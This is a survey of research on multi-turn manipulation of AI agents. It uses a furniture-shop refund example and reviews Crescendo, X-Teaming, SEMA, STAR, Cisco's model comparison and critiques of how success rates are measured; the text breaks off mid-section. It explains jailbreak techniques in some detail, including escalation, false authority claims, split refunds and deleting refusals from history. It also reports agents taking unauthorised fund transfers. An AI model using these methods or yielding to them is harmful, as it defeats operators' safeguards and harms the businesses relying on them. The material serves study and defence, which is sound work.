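# Multi-Turn Manipulation of AI Agents: What Is Known and What Is Untested

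## What multi-turn manipulation of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools such as files, databases, browsers or code. Multi-turn manipulation is an attempt to lead an agent to a result that its operator forbids, over several messages, sessions or tool calls. Each step may look harmless on its own. Multi-turn manipulation is related to jailbreaking, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as submitting prompts designed to get an AI system past its safeguards so that it produces harmful content. Much of the research on jailbreaking concerns chatbots, whose worst output is harmful text. An agent can also send money, delete records or pass on private data. An attacker may obtain a single such action through a conversation in which every sentence is polite and plausible.

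### A refund above the limit

For example, an AI office assistant might answer a furniture shop's customers and issue refunds. Shop policy lets it refund up to $100 per order without a manager's approval. A customer wants a full $400 refund on a desk but isn't entitled to it.

The customer reports a scratch and asks for $95, which the policy allows. The customer then asks the assistant to raise the figure to $105 to cover the delivery charge, and later to $120. This is escalation, which means moving by small steps from an acceptable request to a forbidden one. The request that crosses the limit adds only $10, and by then the assistant has already agreed that the complaint is fair. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, describes the same mechanism in general terms. By the time the request becomes explicit, the model may have accepted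 part of the framing or written something that makes a refusal less likely.

Next the customer claims to be the manager of the branch and asks for $200. This is reframing, which means changing the stated purpose, role or authority behind a request so that it seems acceptable. The assistant cannot tell from the conversation whether the claim is true unless the shop has given it a staff list or a login record. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attack conversations, has separate categories for role-play and appeals to authority, which are both forms of reframing.

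The customer asks for the remaining $200 as four $50 refunds, each for a different part of the desk. This is decomposition, which means splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. A program that compares each payment with the $100 limit will approve all four, even though together they break the rule, because the shop set its limit per order. If the limit were per refund, the four payments would break no rule and the policy would be at fault.

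In practice the three techniques overlap, so Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) let one attack method have several labels in *SoK*, their systematization of the research on multi-turn jailbreaks.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest research counterpart to the desk. It tests a retail agent that has a written policy, 33 tools and a database against a simulated customer who keeps negotiating after a refusal. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the pre-approval the policy requires. In a companion task, a customer asks for the refund on a gift card already on the account, which the policy permits. The benchmark includes both tasks because an assistant that refuses every refund is safe from manipulation but useless to the shop.

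### Turns, replies and history

A turn is one message to the model and its reply. A session is a run of turns that share one conversation history. Write q_t for the message at turn t, r_t for the reply, and H_(t-1) for the history before turn t, meaning the list of all earlier messages and replies. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with M for the model:

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

The model's reply, r_t, depends on the new message, q_t, and on everything before it. The pair (q_t, r_t) is then added to the history, which becomes H_t.

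An attack of T turns is a sequence of messages q_1, ..., q_T. In a single-turn attack, T = 1, so the attacker has one message in which to get the result, and the history H_0 is empty apart from any standing instructions from the operator. A multi-turn attacker has two advantages. First, earlier turns shape the history, so the assistant may agree to a message after four turns of preparation that it would have refused at the start. Second, the attacker can read the reply r_t before choosing q_(t+1). If the assistant balks at $105, for example, the customer can drop the delivery charge and bring up the branch manager instead. An attacker who writes all the messages beforehand has only the first advantage.

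With an agent, the history also holds tool calls and their results, which the user may never see. The whole sequence of messages, replies and tool calls is called the trajectory. A new session starts from an empty H_0, but it doesn't undo what the agent did earlier. The $120 has left the shop's account, and any note the assistant wrote in the customer's file is still there when a later session opens the file.

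### What an agent adds to a chatbot

NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes AI agents from chatbots in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request covers systems whose actions make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously. A person still has to act on a chatbot's harmful output, whereas an agent's tool call takes effect at once.

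*MemLineage* (2026), a proposal for securing agent memory, treats some tools as more sensitive than others, including those that write files, transfer money, send data to outside addresses and run code. An agent often has permission to use such tools when the person talking to it does not. Six national cyber security agencies discuss this danger in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), using an old computer security term, the "confused deputy". A user with few privileges gets a system with many to do what the user could not do directly. For example, the desk customer cannot access the shop's payment system, but the assistant can.

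Memory lets text persist after the session that produced it. In the design that *MemLineage* assumes, the agent, or the program that runs it, writes entries to a store, and a search step later adds a few of them to the next prompt. A false statement stored on Monday can therefore affect a decision on Thursday. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, points out that state also carries over through other channels, such as database rows, shared files and job queues, which often keep no record of which prompt produced a given value.

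Agents also read text from people who are neither their operator nor their user. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a document, email or web page that the agent reads for its task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* treats this as social engineering by a third party and compares it to phishing. Planted instructions can do more than distort an agent's answer. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains that retrieved text can persist over many steps of reasoning, and that an agent with tools can turn a planted instruction into an action. Instructions can also be planted in the descriptions of the tools, which outside suppliers often write and can change later.

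### Four dimensions of the attack surface

The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an attacker can act on it. A threat model covers part of that surface and specifies who the attacker is, which channel they use, what they know and what they want to achieve. Experiments on "multi-turn attacks" can have very different threat models, and four dimensions are enough to distinguish most of them.

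The channel is the route by which the attacker's text reaches the agent: the user's own messages, a document, the agent's memory, or another agent. The desk customer attacks through their own messages. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for staging attacks on agents, includes a refund scenario that uses a document. A user asks a telecom company's agent to summarise a forum thread about troubleshooting, where the attacker has planted text to get a non-refundable gift-card order refunded. That user is innocent, so a defence that looks for suspicious users would miss the attack. When agents work together, the damage can spread, because an attacker who controls one agent can influence any other that accepts whatever it sends.

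Span is the stretch of activity over which the attacker spreads the attempt, which may be one session, several sessions, or several accounts or models. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse across sessions, compares three ways of delivering a split task: all the parts in one message, one part per turn of a single conversation, and each part to a new agent. The parts then have to be rejoined. A file may do this, as in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026), where one session leaves behind material that a later session uses. The attacker may also do it, by asking many harmless questions about a company's staff and systems and then assembling the answers. Span determines what a defender would need to inspect. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that inspect a single turn, a full session, or several linked sessions, and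 an attack spread over separate sessions calls for the last kind. If the sessions run under different accounts or with different companies, a single operator may be unable to link them. Real attackers have split work in this way, including the intruders in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

A multi-turn attack can be planned, with the attacker fixing q_1, ..., q_T before the conversation starts, or responsive, with each message taking account of the replies so far. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) studies a mixed arrangement in which the attacker remembers every earlier attempt but the model under attack receives each new one in a fresh session. The attacker is therefore conducting one long search, while the model receives only single-turn attacks with no history to arouse suspicion.

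How much an attacker can learn from the agent's replies also depends on what the attacker knows at the start. The simulated customer in *TACT-Bench* sees neither the shop's policy nor the list of tools, so it has to find the limits by talking. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), the attacking system has the full policy document and plans its approach around the relevant clauses.

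The last dimension is the goal, which can be a text, a disclosure or an action. A text is harmful because of its content, such as instructions for a crime. A disclosure reveals information the agent holds, such as another customer's address, and an action changes something outside the conversation. Some goals fall between these categories. Jain and colleagues also count forbidden decisions, such as giving a passing audit score to a vendor the attacker favours. Such a decision may or may not lead to an action later.

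The four dimensions give 72 combinations, though not all of them are practical. For example, a person who plants text in a web page seldom sees the agent's replies, and so can hardly respond to them. The desk case combines the user channel, a single session, a responsive attacker, and an action as the goal, and a success rate from that combination is not an estimate for the other 71.

### The basic kinds of safeguard

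Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods, which are training the model on human ratings of its outputs and training it to resist attacks that developers construct. Filters work outside the model. An input filter checks a message or document before the model processes it, and an output filter checks what the model produces before it reaches the user or, in an agent, before a tool call runs. Developers usually combine such measures so that one may catch what another misses.

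How much of the trajectory a filter receives matters as much as how well it classifies. A filter that receives only the current message cannot detect that a $50 refund is the fourth on the same desk.

Operators can also limit what the agent is able to do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares agents to human customer-service staff. Companies expect customers to mislead their staff sometimes, so they use fixed systems to cap the refunds each customer can receive, whatever the employee believes. A payment program that added up the refunds on each order and stopped at $100 would defeat the desk customer's small steps, the false title and the split payments without recognising any of them as manipulation. It could not check whether the scratch was real. When a decision depends on facts like that, an operator can require a person's approval, but the *International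 AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this is often impractical when decisions are fast or numerous.

### Judge, success rate and budget

A judge is the rule, person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. The judge in *TACT-Bench* is mainly a rule that compares the final state of the shop's database with the state that correct handling would have produced, while many chatbot studies use a second language model to grade the replies for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target tasks, that the judge counts as successful attacks. These two rates can differ when a task is attempted more than once. If one of ten attempts at a single task succeeds, the rate is 10 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by tasks.

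The attack budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts the attacker may use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, asks researchers to report the maximum number of turns, whether the conversation resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful response or the completion of a harmful task. The desk customer succeeds at $105, in the second turn, if one harmful response is enough, but not until the last of the four $50 payments goes through if the task must be completed.

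## Experiments on conversations that escalate or reframe a request

Most experiments on escalation and reframing test chatbots. A second language model usually acts as the attacker because it can hold thousands of conversations using the same procedure. These experiments show how refusals weaken over a conversation, but they don't show what an agent would do with its tools after such a conversation.

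### The attack loop

Most attacking programs run the same loop. At turn t, the attacker chooses a message q_t in the light of the history H_(t-1) and the forbidden goal. The model sends its reply, r_t. A judge scores the reply, and depending on the score the attacker goes on to the next step, backs up to an earlier point in the conversation, or restarts with an empty history. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, express the attacker's aim as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker tries to maximise

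E[ max D(r_t, g) ], with the maximum taken over t = 1, ..., N

Here g is the goal, N is the turn limit, D is the judge's score for how fully a reply meets the goal, and E is the average over many conversations. The formula takes the maximum score, so only the highest-scoring reply in each conversation counts, and an attack succeeds even if the assistant refuses nine times and complies once.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan of Microsoft introduced a well-known example, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker opens with a harmless question about the general topic and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, often by referring to the target model's last reply. In the automated version, GPT-4 writes the attacker's messages and judges the replies. When the target model refuses, the program deletes the refused message from that model's history but keeps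 it in its own log, so that GPT-4 can avoid what failed. The target model then receives a different message, with no record of having refused. The program can back up ten times in a run of ten rounds, and the researchers ran it ten times on each task.

Backing up works in chat products that let users edit sent messages. The customer at the furniture shop may not have that option. If the assistant refuses $105 in an email thread, the refusal stays there, and the customer can only continue or start a new thread. Russinovich and colleagues started over when a product did not allow editing.

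Zhang and colleagues describe two programs that restart from the first turn with a new plan if the last turn fails. One of them also retries after each refusal. The number of retries and the strictness of the judge affect success rates so much that figures from different papers are seldom comparable.

### Why earlier turns can weaken a refusal

Russinovich and colleagues suggest that Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text the model wrote. After three helpful replies on a topic, a fourth helpful reply fits the pattern better than a refusal. They compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

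One experiment used Meta's LLaMA-2 70b and a mild task, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The user asked a general question, then a narrower one, and then made the request. The chance of compliance was 99.9 per cent after both questions and 17.3 per cent without the general one. It fell below 1 per cent when the request named the swear word instead of referring back to the model's reply.

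The researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure", which usually leads to compliance, or with "I", which usually leads to an apology. They did not count finished paragraphs, and they tested only one task on one model. Still, the final message was the same in the 17.3 and 99.9 per cent conditions, so the difference must come from the earlier conversation.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how these jailbreaks affect a model's internal representations. Each layer of a model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called a representation. The team trained a small classifier, or probe, to distinguish the representations of harmful replies from those of harmless ones, using 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind. The probe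 correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the tokens held back from training.

The team then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful reply in each fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. As they added turns, the probe tended to classify less of the reply as harmful, and the steepest drop usually came with the first turn added.

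This may explain why circuit breakers, a defence that works well against single messages, did poorly here. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, so they have little to act on if the conversation has made the reply look harmless. Their developers had reported that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8 per cent of the time on average. Automated Crescendo succeeded in 54.2 per cent of attempts against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, and in 64.2 per cent against the original model.

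Two further tests cast doubt on the idea that the model's own words have a special influence. When the team put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, the probe's results hardly changed, so it seems to matter little whether the text appears to be the model's own. When they hid the model's earlier replies, the share classed as harmful rose in some conversations but barely changed in others, where the attacker's messages probably mattered more.

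Five conversations with two versions of one small model are limited evidence for general conclusions. The probe was also trained only on single exchanges, so, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, it may partly be detecting some other difference between those exchanges and a Crescendo conversation.

### Sudden or gradual

Several experiments suggest that much of the drop in a model's resistance happens at the start of an escalating conversation, although the term "escalation" implies a gradual decline.

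Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, built STAR, an attacking program that reframes a request by attaching a role and a purpose to it, then continues over up to seven turns. To test whether the history causes compliance, they kept the last message fixed and changed what came before it. The model complied less often when they shuffled the earlier turns, removed some of them or inserted a refusal. The refusal had the most effect when it came late in the conversation or replaced the first turn. This helps explain why backing up after a refusal is so useful to an attacker, since a refusal left in the history makes the next one more likely.

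It is less clear how much of STAR's success depends on the conversation history. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, STAR succeeded on 94 per cent of the tasks in JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 forbidden requests. When the researchers removed the history, so that every message arrived as a fresh single-turn attempt, the rate fell by about a quarter, to roughly 70 per cent. They take this drop as evidence that the failures depend on what builds up across turns, but repeated single messages were still enough for most of the tasks.

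Measurements inside the model support the same conclusion. Earlier research had identified a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's representations that accompanies refusals. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strength of this pattern in the final layer was 2.35 for the plain forbidden request, 0.13 after STAR's first turn, 0.08 after the second and about -0.01 after the third. About 94 per cent of the fall therefore came with the first turn, when there was hardly any conversation history and the main change was the reframing of the request.

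Li and colleagues conclude that an attack does not need to erode a model's safeguards gradually. That conclusion fits STAR but may not fit attacks that start more gently. Under two other attack programs, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, the refusal pattern stayed substantially positive, and the model's internal state moved back and forth near the boundary between refusing and complying. STAR also replaces refusals in the stored history with harmless replies, which a person using an ordinary chat window cannot do.

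*PsychJail* (2026) tested persuasion tactics on four models and reached a similar result with a different method. The opening turn largely determined whether an attack succeeded, and the tactics that worked varied by model.

*TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in conversations with three messages from a user who wants medical guidance and says it is for treating themselves. Across 4,000 conversations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4 per cent after the first message to 63.0 per cent after the second, then fell to 53.1 per cent after the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4 per cent later included an unsafe one. That figure was 24.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 96.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fall after the third message shows that a model can return to safe replies after giving an unsafe one, but by then the user already has the guidance. Similarly,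 an agent might return to safe behaviour only after it has sent a payment.

Slow pressure may still be a separate danger. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) examined conversations with persistent users that ran up to 101 messages, counting both sides, and found that safe replies became less common in models from several developers. The researchers attribute the decline to sustained persistence, not to the number of turns alone. A test that stops after five or seven turns would miss failures that appear only after dozens of turns.

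### Safety reminders to a jailbroken agent

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, studied how earlier context affects an agent's actions. They used eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 192 simulated work tasks in fields such as banking, logistics and aviation. They froze each task shortly before the agent was due to act and let it continue twice from the same point. They gave the agent a neutral reminder to review its remaining work in one continuation, and in the other they also told it to consider safety and permissions. Half of the histories in the design contained a jailbreak prompt, and the other half had a harmless text in its place.

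In some tasks, the agent could take an unauthorised action, such as transferring funds. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action under both the safety reminder and the neutral reminder in 85.7 per cent of pairs, while Qwen3.6-27B did so in 1.0 per cent. An agent that would have behaved safely anyway also scores low, so the low figure is not evidence that the safety reminder worked. A more direct measure is how often the agent completed the legitimate task safely with the safety reminder but not with the neutral one. Gemma-3-12B had the highest rate, at 19.3 per cent. The safety reminder also stopped Mistral-Small-24B from completing 13.1 per cent of the harmless tasks.

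Wang and colleagues attribute these results to a lingering jailbreak, but their counts do not fully support this. The 85.7 per cent for Qwen3-14B represents 651 of 760 pairs, and at most 384 of those pairs had a jailbreak prompt in the history. At least 267 of the unsafe pairs therefore came from histories without one. Qwen3-14B seems to take many of these actions even without a jailbreak.

The team also examined where in the model the safety reminder takes effect. They copied the internal state from the run with the safety reminder into the run with the neutral reminder, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's next output changed. The change was negligible in the early and middle layers and peaked 96 to 98 per cent of the way through the layers. Copying the state at that depth could switch the agent's next tool call to the one it had made after the safety reminder.

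Changes close to a model's output naturally affect the output more, so the late peak is unsurprising. The tool calls are better evidence because, in most of the models, copying at the late layer changed the tool calls more often than copying halfway through the model or adding random changes of the same size. The experiment used a fixed jailbreak prompt and did not test whether gradual escalation produces the same pattern.

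### From human attackers to trained programs

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers tried to get the models to comply with 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks. Up to three people tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the apparent successes.

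The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7 per cent of the requests against circuit breakers and on 70.4, 75.4 and 87.9 per cent against the other three defences. Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each. The collection also includes successes from a separate experiment on a model trained to forget hazardous knowledge.

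For comparison, the team ran six automated single-turn attacks on the three defences whose models they could download. At least one of the six succeeded on 8.3 per cent of requests against circuit breakers, and on 10.0 and 68.3 per cent against the other two defences. The gap between the human and automated rates is large, but it combines the effect of having several turns with the effect of using human attackers. The study had no group of people restricted to a single message, so it cannot show how much the extra turns contributed. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of rates.

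Crescendo had already shown that a program could run multi-turn attacks without human help. On 50 tasks from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, the program succeeded in 56.2 per cent of attempts against GPT-4 and at least once on 49 of the tasks. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6 per cent of attempts and at least once on every task.

However, programs that choose one message at a time often drift into harmless side topics, as Li, He and colleagues point out in their paper on knowledge-driven attacks. Later programs therefore plan ahead. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between four components. A planner drafts many different conversations for the same goal, an attacker carries them out, a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5, and an optimiser revises a message when the score drops. If a plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner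 extends it.

X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3 per cent of the HarmBench test tasks against GPT-4o and 98.1 per cent against DeepSeek V3. It succeeded on 91.8 per cent against a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been safety-trained on multi-turn attacks from a different program, ActorAttack. ActorAttack succeeded on only 21.4 per cent against that model, which suggests that the training taught the model to resist a particular style of attack. X-Teaming's 96.2 per cent success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet required the largest budget in the study, at 50 plans per task and up to ten turns per conversation. In a separate test on the safety-trained Llama model, success rose from 70.7 per cent with 10 plans to 97.6 per cent with 40.

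*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It practised against another model and received the highest reward when the final reply was harmful, detailed and still relevant to the original request. The attacker plans all of its messages in advance and never sees a reply.

With a single attempt per task, SEMA succeeded on an average of 80.1 per cent of AdvBench tasks across three models, compared with 39.9 per cent for Crescendo and 36.0 per cent for X-Teaming. On GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, SEMA's success rate was 36.0 per cent under one judge and 57.7 per cent under another.

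The comparison put the programs that respond to the model's replies at a disadvantage, so it does not show that reading the replies is useless to an attacker. Feng and colleagues had most of these programs write their conversations against GPT-4.1-mini, then used the same messages on the other models. X-Teaming wrote its conversations against GPT-4o, which was not among the three models in the main results. GPT-4.1-mini was therefore the only one of the three on which Crescendo was responding to the model under test. On that model, SEMA still led Crescendo by 83.3 to 48.5 per cent. SEMA's training used 80 per cent of the AdvBench tasks, but its lead was similar on HarmBench, which was not used in training. Good preparation can evidently make up for not seeing the replies, at least when the goal is to get the model to write a text. An attack scripted in advance would be harder against the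 furniture shop, because the customer has to learn the refund limit from the assistant's answers.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The models in most of these studies are old or small. In May 2026, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 more recent closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. The authors work at Cisco, a networking and security company. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts. The multi-turn test used 1,456 conversations across all 15 models, containing 6,986 separate attacks. Its success rates are calculated per attack, not per conversation.

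Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent, and multi-turn rates from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent. The table lists nine of the models in order of multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | +19.49 |
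| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | -34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | -34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | -26.16 |

The other six were four Claude models and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, with multi-turn rates between 12.18 and 16.20 per cent.

In the single-turn test, GPT-5.4 was among the safest models and Nova 2 Lite among the weakest. In the multi-turn test, GPT-5.4's rate was nine times its single-turn rate and about three times that of Nova 2 Lite. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results don't reliably predict how well a model will hold up over several turns, and their figures support this conclusion.

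The figures do not show how much the extra turns matter. An attacker with several turns can always stop after the first, so more turns alone cannot make an attack weaker. Yet all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks much better in the multi-turn test. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides length, such as the topics or the style of the attacks. Cisco's researchers chose some of their prompts because they were known to succeed often, and a model may be unusually vulnerable to those. The same differences could explain part of the increase for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Pro. To isolate the effect of turns, researchers would have to vary the turn limit while keeping the attacker and its goals the same. Feng and colleagues did something close to this in training SEMA. Against a small Qwen model, attackers did better as the training limit rose to seven turns, but worse with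 a limit of ten.

The cleanest comparison in Cisco's report is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. With reasoning mode on, the model works through a problem before it answers. Under otherwise identical tests, the multi-turn rate was 88.30 per cent with the mode off and 43.47 per cent with it on. Companies that build products on a model often choose this setting for speed or cost, and their users may never know which setting they are using. However, the comparison covers only one model, and 43.47 per cent is still the third-highest rate in the table.

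Cisco also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families of strategy. Across all the models, role-play, a form of reframing, succeeded most often (29.89 per cent), and Crescendo-style escalation succeeded least often (20.04 per cent). Within every family, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Success therefore depended far more on the choice of model than on whether the attacker escalated or reframed.

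Small differences in the table mean little. Each of the 15 models had an average of about 97 of the 1,456 conversations, and attacks within the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. The eight models with rates between 7.89 and 16.20 per cent cannot be reliably ranked. Figures for individual topics are even less reliable, since most are based on five attacks per model.

Cisco used its own taxonomy for the categories and its existing testing process to judge success. The report does not say how often human and automated reviewers in that process agreed. The results also reflect a single point in time, and the authors warn that new attacks or model updates could change the order.

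Most importantly for agents, Cisco tested the models without the operator's instructions, content filters and other controls that a finished product would have. Cisco also notes that long tasks and tasks involving tools may be under-represented. GPT-5.4's 24.68 per cent therefore does not estimate how often a shop assistant built on it would pay a refund above the limit.

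## Studies of what attack success rates measure

A ten-turn attack has ten chances to obtain a forbidden reply, while many single-turn tests allow one. It also produces ten replies that a judge may misclassify. Either effect can raise the success rate even if the conversation doesn't weaken the model's resistance. Several studies have therefore tried to measure how much of a reported rate comes from the conversation itself, the number of tries, and a lenient judge.

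### Repeated tries

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent. For a chance p and K tries, the formula is:

P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^K

In this example the model has no memory of earlier tries and the attacker learns nothing from them. The success rate is still 10 per cent when counted by attempt and 65 per cent when counted by task.

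*AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attacker, reports a success rate of 35 per cent for single-turn attacks and 86 per cent over five turns, and attributes the increase to the attacker adapting during the exchange. However, five independent tries with a 35 per cent chance each would succeed about 88 per cent of the time, so the two figures don't show whether the conversation helped. The 88 per cent figure assumes that every task is equally hard. If single-turn attacks always succeeded on 35 per cent of the tasks and never on the rest, five tries would still give 35 per cent. Settling the question would require trying the single-turn attack five times on each task and comparing the resulting success rate with the 86 per cent.

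In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2-7B once each, without any jailbreak, and none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times with the same wording. Half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the strictest of three judges, while one author who read the replies informally put the figure at about 42 per cent. They ran the model in Ollama at its default randomness setting. Llama 2-7B is small and old, but the result shows that a refusal on the first try is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

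Simply repeating a request can rival elaborate attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness turned up. At least one reply was judged a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88 per cent with a similar number of tries. The two studies' judges were not identical, and both figures were easier to reach because many of the requests were hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues still reasonably ask that anyone who reports the best of K tries first show that the attack beats K plain repetitions.

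They also found a published comparison in which one method had 392 replies per request and its rival had one. The reported success rates were 89 and 31 per cent respectively. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds on 1 per cent of tries has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss real successes and can count harmless replies as successes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For attacks with one reply each, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as:

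reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 - α)

In their example, attacks on two models succeed equally often (α = 0.5), and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of each model's replies. The reported success rates are 60 and 46 per cent because the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model's replies, but 0.76 and 0.16 on the second's. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

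False positives also accumulate with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will still flag at least one reply in 64 per cent of tasks with 50 tries each, even if the model never gives a harmful reply. This error especially affects long multi-turn attacks with many retries, since one flagged reply is usually enough to count as a success.

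*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evidence of the same problem in practice. The team collected 6,642 human labels for four open-weight models' replies to five kinds of single-turn attack. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the automated judge but the lowest after the team corrected for false positives.

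The team also tested four widely used judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This result applies to doubtful cases rather than to all replies, because the labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But doubtful cases determine the success rate when one flagged reply is enough to count an attack as successful.

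Other judges miss many harmful replies. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured judges' precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful replies that are flagged). A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 50 of 100 replies were harmful, a judge with the classifier's precision and recall would report about 58 successful attacks, while one with the lowest recall would report 3 or 4.

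Judging success by keywords can be even less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. Its measured success rate was 96.0 per cent with a judge that only looked for common refusal phrases, and 2.7 per cent with a language model that graded the content. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

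Multi-turn attacks make judging harder. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) applied seven judges to about 563,000 replies from 16 models. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.23 overall and 0.095 for decomposition attacks, which split a task into harmless-looking parts. The judges disagreed partly because they use different criteria. Some check whether the model complied with the request, and others check whether the text falls into a listed category of harm. A reply to one part of a split task may meet the first criterion but not the second.

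Some evidence supports automated judges. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge made up of several cooperating models. The attack success rate it measured differed from the human one by only 0.34 per cent, compared with 8 to 12 per cent for simpler judges. Its agreement score was 0.80, close to the human level of 0.84, but it cost more to run. A judge that does well on one collection of replies may do badly on another, so researchers need to check it against human labels for the attack and model they are studying.

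Attack success is easier to judge with agents when the forbidden result is an action. A rule can check whether the furniture shop's ledger contains a $105 refund without interpreting any text. Judges are still a problem when the attacker's goal is a text, or a disclosure that the agent paraphrases. In every case, the number of tries affects the success rate.

### Five attacks under the same rules

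*MT-JailBench* (Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) examines both influences for multi-turn attacks. It rebuilds five published attacks in one framework: Crescendo, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker. It tests each attack against four models, using the same 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench.

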